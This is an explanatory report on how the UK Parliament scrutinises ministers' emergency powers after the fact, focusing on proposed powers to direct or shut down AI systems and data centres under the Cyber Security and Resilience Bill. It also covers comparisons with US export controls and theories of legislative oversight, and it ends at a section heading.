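# Legislative oversight, after the fact, of executive emergency powers over AI systems

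## What are emergency powers, and how does a legislature check them afterwards?

An emergency power legally allows ministers or a president to respond immediately to an urgent threat, with fewer prior checks than usual. Governments have long held such powers for wars, strikes, epidemics and terrorist attacks. Some are now taking or considering them for artificial intelligence (AI). For example, 2026 amendments to a UK cyber security bill would let ministers order AI systems or data centres to be shut down.

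A bill usually takes weeks or months to pass through the British Parliament, which consists of an elected House of Commons and an unelected House of Lords, and for parts of the year neither House sits. An emergency may require faster action, so the law lets the minister act first and Parliament reviews the result later through reports, debates, votes, committee reviews or inquiries. This is usually called after-the-fact (or ex post) oversight. According to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021), the principle behind it is that exceptional powers are "lent, not granted", and the executive should return them as soon as it can. In Britain, Parliament's means of getting them back depend heavily on which law the minister used.

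### Where the power comes from

The broadest source of emergency powers is a general statute, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers almost any grave emergency. Ministers more often use a statute about one subject, such as energy, water or infectious disease. England's Covid-19 lockdowns rested mainly on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) defends this practice, arguing that Parliament has already judged such powers proportionate to a particular scenario, and that the people who must use or obey them know them in advance. But Parliament may have made that judgment long before, with a different use in mind. It last considered the lockdown powers in 2008, and the House of Lords Constitution Committee observed that it may not have foreseen then that healthy people would be confined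 to their homes.

If no existing law gives the government the powers it needs, it can ask Parliament to pass a new one quickly. A bill normally waits two weeks between its publication and its first main debate, with further gaps before each later stage. *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, a guide from the think tank Institute for Government, explains how ministers can shrink those gaps to almost nothing. The Coronavirus Act 2020 passed in three sitting days.

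Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 in one day. Ministers feared that the Chinese owner of British Steel would shut its blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, and recalled Parliament during its Easter break. The Commons met at eleven o'clock on Saturday 12 April to receive the bill and held its main debate the same day (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 2025). According to Tasneem Ghazi's *Anything but Ironclad*, an article for the Constitution Society, the government had published the text less than two hours before the debates began. MPs debated it for under three hours and peers for under four. The Lords agreed to it without amendment, and the Speaker announced royal assent before the Commons rose (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Parliament voted to give ministers the power in general, but did not vote on any particular use of it.

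### Regulations and directions

Ministers use emergency powers mainly through regulations and directions. Regulations are secondary legislation, which is law that ministers make under a power in an Act. They typically apply to everyone in a place or line of business, as the Covid-19 rules on gatherings did, and usually take the form of a statutory instrument, a type of document for which Parliament has standard procedures. A direction is a binding order from a minister to a named company or regulator, such as an order telling one AI company to switch off one system, and it involves no vote.

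Under the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, the Business Secretary can direct a steel company to keep its furnaces in use, sign contracts or appoint particular officers. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, the minister can do anything with those assets that the company could do. Disobeying a direction is a crime that carries up to two years in prison. The Act does not require the minister to show Parliament a direction or report on one, and it has no sunset clause, which is a provision that ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Either House can annul the regulations that set up a compensation scheme, but Parliament has no formal say over the directions themselves.

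Ghazi notes that two Lords committees have called such directions "disguised legislative instruments". There is a case for scrutinising them less than regulations, since a direction binds one firm rather than the whole population. But they still need some scrutiny, and an Act that creates a power of direction can include a duty to report on its use. Here, ministers only promised to update Parliament every four sitting weeks. The Commons did not consider repealing the Act until June 2026, as part of a bill to nationalise steel companies.

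### The forms of oversight and their default rules

The most useful thing to know about any form of oversight is its default rule, which determines what happens to the power or order if the legislature does nothing. The default matters because legislatures are busy and usually do not act.

| Form of oversight | What legislators can do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Document laid before Parliament | Read it and, for some instruments, vote to annul it | The measure continues |
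| Periodic report | Read it and question ministers | The measure continues |
| Debate without a vote | Put criticism on the record | The measure continues |
| Yes-or-no renewal vote | Keep the powers or end them | Depends on the Act |
| Approval within a deadline | Approve or reject | The measure lapses |
| Committee review | Take evidence and publish findings | The measure continues |
| Independent inquiry | Act on its findings, or not | The measure continues, if it is still in force |

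The first five rows are ordered from weakest to strongest by their power to stop a measure. Committees and inquiries cannot stop one, but they belong at the strong end because they can find out far more than legislators can in a debate.

Laying a document before Parliament means formally placing it before both Houses. This makes the document available but does not itself trigger any further action. Erskine May's *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, part of the standard manual of British parliamentary procedure, notes that an Act may require ministers to lay an instrument with no proceedings to follow. Many instruments are instead subject to the "negative procedure", under which either House can annul the instrument, normally within 40 days, but those who object must act to stop it.

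When a law requires periodic reports, a minister must give a written account by a set date. Under the Coronavirus Act 2020, the government had to report every two months on the state of the Act's provisions. In a debate without a vote, a minister must also answer in person. The Lords held one about the steel Act on 23 October 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd October 2025* (2025) reproduces the motion, which was that the House "takes note" of the Act. The Act would have stayed in force however strongly peers criticised it.

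How well a renewal vote checks emergency powers depends on the wording of the Act. The Coronavirus Act required ministers to arrange a Commons vote every six months "as far as practicable". If MPs had refused to renew some or all of the provisions, ministers would have had 21 days to end them. Only a refusal triggered this deadline, so without a vote the powers would have continued until the Act's sunset clause took effect after two years. A committee of MPs also complained that the "take it or leave it" vote gave members no way to object to one power while keeping the rest, according to the news article *MPs say parliament was not given enough of a say on Covid laws*.

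When regulations need approval by a deadline, they lapse if Parliament does nothing. In the ordinary "draft affirmative" procedure, ministers show Parliament a draft and cannot make it law until both Houses agree. In the urgent version, the "made affirmative" procedure, regulations can take effect at once but need Parliament's approval within a set time, usually 28 or 40 days. Erskine May gives the example of a power in the Banking Act 2009 that lets ministers skip the draft if they must, in which case the instrument expires after 28 days without approval.

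The 28-day period can last longer than 28 calendar days because, according to the UK Parliament's own description of the procedure, the clock stops when both Houses rise. The legal blogger ObiterJ (2020) noted in *Civil Contingencies Act* that approval under the 1984 public health Act can likewise wait until an adjourned House returns. If the regulations lapse, whatever officials did while they were in force generally remains valid. A measure that achieves its purpose within two weeks may therefore never reach its approval deadline.

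A joint committee of both Houses checks whether each statutory instrument is legally sound, and the Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines its policy, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The Legislative Process* (2018). The two committees' reports can embarrass a minister or give opponents arguments, but they do not stop the instrument.

Independent inquiries examine the use of emergency powers in the most depth, but they come last. The official inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic recommended that the draft procedure should be standard in emergencies, that regulations made by the urgent route should typically expire within two months, and that ministers should report every two months. In its 2026 response, the UK Government agreed that such devices "can be useful" but left the choice of procedure to "the governments at that time". Later governments therefore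 decide whether to act on what an inquiry finds.

### The Civil Contingencies Act 2004

The Civil Contingencies Act combines the strictest of these devices. Its emergency provisions, in Part 2, cover events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom or part of it, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The Act defines damage to human welfare as loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, to communications, to transport or to health services. The definition does not mention AI, but an AI failure that cut off electricity or payments on a large scale would meet it.

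A minister may make emergency regulations only if the emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and if the measures are necessary and urgent, appropriate, and in proportion to the threat. The Cabinet Office calls these conditions the "triple lock". If they are met, the regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could do, including allowing property to be seized or destroyed without compensation and empowering someone to give spoken directions. They cannot impose military service, ban strikes, create offences punishable by more than three months in prison or amend the Human Rights Act.

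Several clocks then start to run:

- The minister must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable.
- They lapse seven days after that unless both Houses have approved them.
- Even with approval, they lapse 30 days after the minister made them. The minister can make new ones, which need approval in their turn.
- If either House is on a break that would last more than five days, its Speaker must arrange for it to meet within five. If Parliament stands prorogued, the formal gap between sessions, the monarch must summon it within the same time.

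The two Houses can also amend the regulations by passing matching resolutions. They cannot do this with ordinary secondary legislation, as the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings* confirms.

The duty to recall Parliament is unusual because the government can normally choose whether to seek a recall. The Hansard Society's *How is Parliament recalled?* (2024), a guide by a charity that studies Parliament, explains that in normal circumstances only ministers can ask the Speaker to bring the Commons back, usually with 36 to 72 hours' notice. A government can therefore avoid questions in August by not asking. The 2004 Act largely removes that choice, but during a general election no Parliament exists to recall, and ObiterJ noted that the Act makes no provision for a Parliament that physically cannot meet.

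The Cabinet Office confirmed in July 2026 that the Part 2 powers "have never been used". Governments used the Act's predecessor, the Emergency Powers Act 1920, 12 times, the last in 1974, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2020) at Cambridge.

In 2020 ministers justified the change by arguing that the Act was meant for a "bolt from the blue", not a pandemic that could be seen coming, and that using it would invite a successful legal challenge. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that this did not "stack up". Other witnesses, including the former Supreme Court judges Baroness Hale and Lord Sumption, pointed to a real obstacle in the Act itself, which rules out emergency regulations if existing law would be enough without a risk of serious delay. If they are right, each new statute with its own emergency powers makes the strict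 general Act harder to use.

Many of the committee's witnesses were harsher, arguing that relying on the 1984 Act let the government avoid scrutiny. Regulations under that Act have no fixed time limit, and Parliament cannot amend them. The committee shared much of this criticism but did not think the 2004 Act would solve every problem, because its powers are far broader and Parliament would have had to reapprove large batches of regulations every 30 days. Expert evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) went further and argued that the 2004 Act is not generally suitable for health emergencies. The inquiry itself asked the government to consider using it as a stopgap until Parliament could pass something more specific, and ministers must lay a review before Parliament by March 2027. The strict model has never been used, so it is unclear whether its seven-day votes would restrain ministers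 or become a formality.

### Majorities and the timetable

These votes may be a formality, because British governments usually have a majority in the Commons and rarely lose there. They also control most of the House's time, so it matters a great deal whether a measure continues or lapses by default. If it continues, its opponents need a debate to end it, and ministers largely decide which debates take place. If it lapses, ministers have to hold a debate by a fixed date and give reasons for renewing it, though they will almost certainly win.

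That debate may not be thorough. The Hansard Society's *Changing EU 'exit day'* explains that the Commons usually sends affirmative instruments to a one-off committee, which has at most 90 minutes for most of them. The Lords Constitution Committee wrote in 2018 that without a genuine risk of defeat, and with no power to amend, Parliament was doing "little more than rubber‑stamping".

The same voting arithmetic decides whether a law includes oversight duties at all. When the steel bill reached the Lords in 2025, peers had prepared four safeguards, which Ghazi lists: two versions of a sunset clause, a report every six months, and a regular motion for both Houses to debate whether the Act was still necessary. The minister offered the four-weekly updates instead, and peers did not vote on any of the safeguards. In June 2026 the opposition tried again, on the nationalisation bill. Valerie Vaz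 MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* records that MPs voted 251 to 145 against requiring ministers to make a statement to Parliament, before taking over a steel company, about the liabilities they would take on. The bill became the *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* on 15 July.

Members of a governing majority can still be persuaded. Although Parliament spent only three days on the Coronavirus Bill, the government made concessions on the treatment of the dead after the Labour MP Naz Shah and about 100 colleagues objected that the bill ignored religious burial. In the Lords, the government has no built-in majority. If peers reject an affirmative instrument, it cannot stand even if the Commons has approved it, but they have used that power only occasionally.

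## What emergency powers over AI are governments taking, and what must they report?

Bargaining over oversight duties has also shaped Britain's main proposal for emergency powers over AI, the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The bill would update 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and health, to protect their computer systems. It would extend those duties to large data centres and to managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, and would let ministers give companies binding directions on national security grounds. Some MPs and peers wanted it to let ministers shut down AI systems as well.

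On 6 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, and it reached the Lords on 17 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons had passed it the day before without a final vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Lords then amended it. MPs considered the amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on the same wording before a bill can become an Act, so the disputed parts could still change. Clause numbers below follow the version that reached the Lords in June.

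### The powers and the duties attached to them

Clause 43, the bill's central power, would let a Secretary of State direct a regulated company if a compromise of its computer systems, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security. In August 2026 the government proposed a second power, to give "vendor-related directions", which could stop companies from using a particular supplier's products. It also proposed an urgent route for the regulations that decide which companies can receive directions. Backbench MPs proposed last-resort powers that would cover shutting down a whole data centre or an AI system running in one. Each measure comes with different duties towards Parliament.

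| Measure | What ministers would owe Parliament | Can they withhold it for national security? | If Parliament does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 43 direction | A copy of the direction | Yes | The direction continues |
| Vendor-related direction | A published notice and a yearly count | The notice, in part; not the count | The direction continues |
| Urgent regulations on who can receive directions | The regulations, for approval by both Houses | No | The regulations lapse after 28 days |
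| Last-resort shutdown direction | A report with reasons within seven days, and steps towards a debate | No | The direction continues |
| Closing premises or turning off systems under the last-resort amendment | Nothing | There is nothing to withhold | The closure continues |

Only the regulations would lapse by default, and they settle who can receive an order rather than what the order requires.

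### Directions under clause 43

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Kanishka Narayan, the minister who took the bill through the Commons, telling MPs on 16 June that a clause 43 direction could make a company "cease using and isolate an AI model". The direction would go to the company using the model, such as a water supplier. It is less clear whether it could go to the model's developer. In August, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, tabled an amendment to the definition of a regulated digital service to find out whether the definition covered generative AI (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

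The government's August amendments would widen the group of possible recipients. According to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), ministers could make regulations naming anyone whose activity they consider essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society, as well as anyone whose goods or services such an activity depends on. A developer whose model handles a bank's payments would plausibly qualify.

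Clause 55 would require the minister to lay a clause 43 direction before Parliament, unless doing so would harm national security. A minister can use clause 43 only when national security is at risk, so the risk that prompts a direction will often also be a reason to keep it secret. Ministers relied on a similar exception in the Telecommunications Act 1984 to keep directions to telecoms companies secret.

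When a committee of MPs examined clause 43 on 10 February 2026, the Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, asked the minister, Narayan, to confirm that "somebody, or some mechanism of Parliament" would be able to scrutinise directions even if ministers had redacted them. Narayan answered "Yes." Two weeks later Spencer read the exchange back to the committee on a point of order, as Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records, because a letter received in the meantime said only that alternatives "could be used".

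In committee the minister promised that someone in Parliament would see a redacted order, but the letter offered this only as a possibility. Neither statement changes the bill, so a later minister could ignore both.

One obvious candidate for the job is the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies and can see classified material. In June the Conservatives proposed a new clause 15, which would have made the government review cyber threats from hostile states every year. Ministers would have published what they could and sent the rest to the committee. Narayan refused, saying that such a report fell outside the committee's remit, which is defined by a 2013 Act and a memorandum with the Prime Minister, although the government was reviewing the memorandum. The clause dealt with threat reports rather than directions, and MPs did not vote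 on it. But if the remit does not cover a report on hostile states' cyber-attacks, it seems unlikely to cover an order to disconnect an AI model.

Peers put forward two ideas that would have cost ministers less:

- A Conservative amendment in the Lords, again about threat reports, would have let ministers withhold a report on security grounds but made them tell Parliament that they had done so. If the same rule applied to directions, MPs would at least know that there was something to ask about.
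- Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed letting companies appeal to a tribunal against penalties for disobeying a direction, which the Lords Constitution Committee had recommended. The tribunal would have judged the merits of the decision and not merely its legality. It could have heard secret evidence without the company present, while someone else represented the company's interests.

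The second idea would help a company that disobeyed and then challenged its penalty, but it would not help the public if the company quietly obeyed.

### Vendor-related directions

Baroness Lloyd, the cybersecurity minister, said the second power meant the government could "act before a threat materialises", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. To make an order, the minister would need to consider that a company's use, or potential use, of a supplier's goods, services or facilities could put national security at risk, and that the order was necessary and proportionate. The order could ban a product or make the company disable what it had already installed. The supplier could be anywhere in the world.

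The wording does not mention AI, but a model that an electricity company rents from a foreign developer is a service, so a minister could use this power to remove it from a whole sector, one customer at a time. This may be an easier way to stop a model than shutting the building it runs in, because that building may be in another country.

Ministers would have to consult both the company and the supplier first, as far as practicable, and state their reasons. They could skip either step on national security grounds. They could also forbid the company to reveal that the direction exists.

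After giving a direction, ministers would have to publish a notice "as soon as practicable", naming the company directed, giving the date the direction took effect and summarising the direction and the reasons for it. They could leave out anything that would be contrary to national security or might unreasonably harm someone's commercial interests. Martin pointed out that they would not have to name the supplier. He compared the scheme with the law Britain used to restrict equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its 5G networks. That law requires ministers to publicly designate a supplier as a risk before acting against it and to send it a copy of the direction, but the new scheme requires neither.

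The yearly report to Parliament would cover the number of directions, the kinds of services and sectors involved, and how many directions ministers had changed or withdrawn. This duty has no national security exception, so the count is the only information ministers could not withhold. But a direction given in the first month of a reporting year might not be counted for nearly a year, and the number would not show whether any direction was justified. Conservative peers tried to add the reasons for directions arising from a planned scheme under which companies would have to refer certain purchases to ministers in advance.

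The count would also leave out clause 43 directions, the ones Narayan said could isolate an AI model. Parliament could therefore know how many suppliers' products ministers had restricted but not how many systems they had ordered companies to disconnect.

The bill is much stricter with companies than with ministers. A regulated company that suffers a serious cyber incident would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter. No clause sets a deadline in hours or days for a minister's notice of a vendor-related direction.

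### Regulations in urgent cases

Ministers would need regulations naming the recipient, or its type, before giving anyone a vendor-related direction or giving a clause 43 direction to a company outside the existing regulated sectors. Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations in draft first. If the minister declared the matter urgent, the made affirmative procedure would apply instead, with a 28-day deadline for approval.

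The time limit for a vote would pause whenever either House was on a break of more than four days, so regulations a minister made at the start of the summer break could stay in force until the autumn without a vote.

Directions already given to companies would apparently remain valid after a lapse, but the wording is unclear on whether companies must keep obeying them. The minister could also make new regulations immediately.

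### The last-resort powers, line by line

The proposal aimed most directly at AI was new clause 12, tabled by Labour MP Alex Sobel with 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) gives the full text. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has also called for emergency powers over AI.

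The clause would not itself create a power. It says that regulations "may" give the Secretary of State last-resort powers to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they use or deploy. If ministers never made the regulations, the power would never exist. If they did, a minister could use it only on reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- There is a security or operational compromise of an important network or information system.
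- An AI system that a data centre uses or deploys has caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not it acted autonomously.
- The compromise has a reasonable likelihood of leading to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant weakening of national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This test is demanding because it requires "reasonable grounds to believe", which a court can examine. A vendor-related direction depends instead on what the minister "considers" to be the case. The test also requires that a compromise has already happened, whereas clause 43 would let a minister act on the threat of one.

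The definitions narrow the power again, perhaps by accident. A data centre "uses or deploys" an AI system only if it makes the system available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model still in training, or one that only its developer's staff can use, would not meet that definition, however dangerous it became. The clause requires emergency preparations at data centres that train AI systems, so its drafters evidently had training in mind, but the trigger for the power does not cover it.

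After giving a shutdown direction, the minister would have to lay a report before Parliament "setting out the direction and the reasons for it", as soon as reasonably practicable and within seven days at most. The minister would also have to "take all reasonable steps" to arrange a debate on the report in each House as soon as reasonably practicable.

On paper this is the strongest reporting duty that anyone proposed for the bill. It sets a deadline, requires reasons and contains no national security exception. Without such an exception, the duty may be too strict to work. After an attack through an AI system, a report giving full reasons might show other attackers where the weakness was. A minister with no lawful way to redact the report might hesitate to give the direction, or might use clause 43 instead and avoid the duty.

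The duty to arrange a debate is weaker. Ministers do not control the business of the House of Lords, so some allowance for failure makes sense there, but in the Commons the government could nearly always find an hour or two. Courts keep out of Parliament's proceedings, so a judge is unlikely to rule on whether a minister tried hard enough. Unlike the Civil Contingencies Act, the clause also does not require Parliament to be recalled. If a minister shut down a data centre in early August, both Houses might first debate it in September.

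The debate would not end in a vote on the direction, and the direction would not expire. The minister would not have to report to Parliament again on what the shutdown had cost, whether the suspicion had proved correct, or when the system came back on. The clause does provide for "post-mortem processes" before a data centre can reopen, including incident reporting and steps to prevent a repeat. These requirements apply to the operator, and nobody has to show Parliament the results.

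This matters because shutting down a data centre to stop an AI system could also cut off hospitals, shops and banks that had nothing to do with it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Sobel opened his speech in June by quoting the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". After a few days, the most useful question for Parliament might be whether the shutdown was still worth the disruption, but the clause sets no fixed occasion for Parliament to ask it.

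Regulations under the clause would have to make data centres install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Breaking these requirements would be a crime. The regulations could also let the minister, or someone the minister had designated, close the premises, turn systems off or take any other action needed to control the risk if they reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence or might be about to.

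The duty to report to Parliament covers only a direction "under subsection (1)", which is the shutdown power. It does not cover these enforcement powers, although they could have exactly the same effect. As the clause is worded, closing premises or turning off systems for a suspected breach would not require an emergency. An official could in principle shut a data centre because it seemed about to miss a compulsory exercise, and Parliament would receive no report. Ministers might write narrower regulations than the clause allows, but it would not require them to.

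By contrast, the safeguard for operators covers the enforcement powers but not shutdown directions. If the minister used the enforcement powers, the operator would get written notice with reasons and could apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. According to Hansard, Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who spoke for the clause, told the Commons that any operator who received a direction would have an immediate right to a High Court review, but the text does not provide that right. An operator facing a shutdown direction would have only ordinary judicial review, in which a court decides whether a decision was lawful.

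A shutdown direction would require a report to Parliament but would not open the special court route, while an enforcement closure would open that route but require no report. Extending each safeguard to both powers would have been an easy fix.

The minister would also have to report to Parliament every six months, even if no emergency had occurred, on the causes and potential causes of AI emergencies. These reports would have to discuss hostile uses of AI, autonomous cyber-attacks and the development of systems that could escape human oversight, including "superintelligent AI". They would not have to cover the government's response to these dangers or include how often ministers had used their powers.

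### Why the government resisted

MPs debated new clause 12 on 16 June but did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz MP lists three amendments that went to a vote that day, on digital sovereignty, a register of hostile foreign powers, and sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial. All three lost by at least 84 votes.

Narayan mainly argued that ministers did not need the new clause because the bill already let them order a company to isolate an AI model. He called the existing powers a backstop that would allow swift action in an unexpected threat. He also said they balanced the need for stability among regulated companies with proper accountability. The minister agreed to Sobel's request for a meeting about the issue.

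This is a fair reply about the power itself. Clause 43 has a lower threshold than the last-resort clause, and it may well be enough for a single model in a single regulated company. But the reply does not address the supporters' point about preparation. A direction is useful only if the operator can carry it out and tell that it is genuine, which is why the last-resort clause requires secure channels and rehearsals. Ward argued that the cost of preparing would be minimal compared with the losses from a major cyber-attack, though she gave no figure.

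The minister's reply also did not address parliamentary oversight. If clause 43 does much the same job as the last-resort power, it could carry the same seven-day report and debate. The government kept clause 43, the wider power, with a weaker duty, and nobody forced it to explain why the stronger duty could not apply to both.

Lord Clement-Jones proposed his own version of the last-resort powers in the Lords, and the government resisted that version too. In early September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The main objection was that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology, because a kill switch in Britain cannot control a model that runs abroad.

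Most of the pressure in Parliament was for ministers to take more power. The Lords National Resilience Committee wrote in November that the government "appears complacent" about hostile states and urged it to widen the scope of cyber regulation (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth*, has a section headed "Power to stop". The oversight duties in the last-resort clause were part of a larger request, and they failed when that request failed.

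### The government's own AI clause

On 19 October 2026 the UK government tabled its own AI amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its stated purpose was to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

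Both accounts describe a power to investigate, not a power to shut anything down. This power could still help with oversight, because a government that can inspect a system after an incident can tell Parliament more than one that must rely on the developer's word. Whether Parliament would receive that information depends on the reporting duties in the clause and in the later regulations.

Critics complained that Parliament had too little time to scrutinise the amendment, and the dates support that complaint. The government tabled the amendment 11 months after the bill entered Parliament. MPs had finished their detailed examination of the bill in February and passed it in June, so they could not examine the new clause in committee or question witnesses about it. They could first consider it on 24 November, five weeks after it was tabled, when they had to deal with the Lords amendments as a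 group. Much of the substance will be set later in regulations, which Parliament normally cannot amend.

### The United States

The American government has already used an executive power against particular AI models. Ward told the Commons in June 2026 that, in the past week, the Trump administration had cited national security to impose an export control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. She said the administration had decided that nobody outside the United States should have access to them. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the decision slightly differently, as a withdrawal of foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, according to Westminster Brief.

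Export controls are an old kind of law that Congress wrote mainly for physical goods and military technology. The executive can apply them to a new product without another vote in Congress, much as British ministers used the 1984 public health Act for lockdowns. In July, members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917).

An export control can affect users abroad much as a shutdown would. A British hospital that relied on a restricted model could lose it as suddenly as if a minister in London had ordered the data centre to close. Onwurah raised the case to show how a foreign government's decision could disrupt British public services. After-the-fact oversight is limited in such cases because an executive answers only to its own legislature. Congress can demand an explanation from the officials who made the order, but the British Parliament can question only its own ministers,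 who may know little about the reasons for it.

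## How could a report or a debate after the event restrain a minister?

Even a legislature that can question the right officials usually does so only after the order has taken effect. By then a hospital may have spent days without a working system, and a report cannot undo that. If a duty to report restrains a minister at all, it does so beforehand, because the minister expects to have to explain the order and so gives a narrower one, or none. Political scientists call this the effect of anticipated reactions. For example, an employee who knows that the accounts department reads every expense claim books a cheaper hotel, so the department never has to refuse the claim.

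### From the report back to the decision

A report or debate after the event can restrain a minister only if the use of the power comes to light, someone able to judge it examines it, and that scrutiny could lead to consequences the minister wants to avoid.

Disclosure is the easiest of these conditions both to write into law and to remove. If a minister can withhold a direction on national security grounds, as clause 43 of the cyber security bill would allow, the other conditions hardly matter.

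Judging the order is harder. An MP who reads a notice that a company must stop using a particular AI model learns almost nothing about whether the model was dangerous. To judge that, the MP needs the evidence the minister had, some help understanding it, and time.

The penalty may be bad press, a hostile committee report or a refusal to grant the next power the minister asks for, even without defeat in a vote. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight*, a formal model of American committee hearings, treats a hearing as a signal of how likely the committee is to make the effort to pass a bill that overrules an agency. An agency that heeds the signal may make concessions before anyone drafts the bill. A debate without a vote could work the same way at Westminster, if ministers think the backbenchers who complain today may rebel later.

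Ministers also differ in how much they care about a critical report or debate. One who hopes for promotion has more to lose than one about to retire, and a minister who wants to look tough may welcome the opposition's criticism as publicity.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these conditions combine. The numbers are purely illustrative, and only the comparisons between them mean anything.

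Expected cost of misuse = chance of disclosure × chance of a penalty once disclosed × size of the penalty

Suppose the penalty for misusing an emergency power is 100, where 100 is roughly as bad for a minister as losing their job. Suppose also that a reporting duty makes disclosure 90% likely, and that MPs, who are busy and mostly loyal, punish one in twenty of the misuses they hear about. The expected penalty is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If a national security exception cuts the chance of disclosure to 20%, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1. A minister who stood to gain 3 on the same scale from a misuse, say by shutting down an AI system to look decisive, would hold back under the reporting duty alone but go ahead if the exception applied.

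A rule that the measure lapses unless Parliament approves it can deter misuse in two ways. It raises the chance of a penalty, because a debate has to take place. If the penalty is 90, raising that chance from 5% to 15% raises the expected penalty from 4.5 to 13.5. The rule can also reduce the benefit of misuse. Suppose an unjustified order brings the minister a benefit of 1 for each week it lasts. If it continues by default for a year, it is worth 52, and an expected penalty of 4.5 will not deter the minister. If it lapses after four weeks because the minister would rather drop it than defend it, it is worth 4, which is less than the expected penalty. Lapsing does not reduce the benefit of an order that delivers all of it on the first day.

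The formula overstates the effect of reporting duties because it treats every order as equally likely to be disclosed. The minister chooses what to withhold and has most reason to withhold the worst orders, so an average disclosure rate of 20% could mean that harmless orders are almost always disclosed and abuses almost never. The formula also omits a harm that reporting can cause. A justified order can look bad too, and a minister who fears the report may hesitate when acting quickly would have saved lives.

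### Who does the looking

How often anyone competent examines an order depends on how the legislature organises its oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe both. On patrol, legislators look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing officials in the field and holding hearings. This is direct but takes a lot of work. With fire alarms, legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch officials, then wait for a complaint. Alarms take little work for legislators, so a legislature that seems to ignore the executive may have chosen a less demanding way of watching it.

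But legislators have to respond when an alarm is raised. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that scholars know far more about the rules for raising an alarm than about why individual legislators decide to intervene, although the rules sometimes depend on their doing so. Each member may prefer to leave the work to a colleague, and Parliament as a whole then does less of it than its members would like.

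Alarms also give legislators a second account to compare with the official one. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes scholars as divided over how far legislators can trust what officials tell them. Some assume that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating a power amounts to giving it up. Others assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. This disagreement applies directly to a minister's report on the minister's own order.

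Oversight that relies on complaints works much better for some emergency powers than for others. Millions of people can object to a lockdown because it affects everybody. A direction affects one company, and the minister may be able to forbid that company to mention it. The company may not want to complain anyway if the same department regulates it or buys from it. A hospital that loses a service because of an order may never learn the cause. Parliament therefore cannot rely on complaints about secret directions and is left with more labour-intensive oversight, such as a committee with access to classified material that asks to see every order.

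*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes that congressional oversight significantly affects what agencies do. Both works deal with oversight in general, and their findings may not carry over to emergency orders. Agencies meet the same committees year after year and have a relationship to protect, whereas a minister may give only one emergency order in a career.

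### Is it the legislature or the public?

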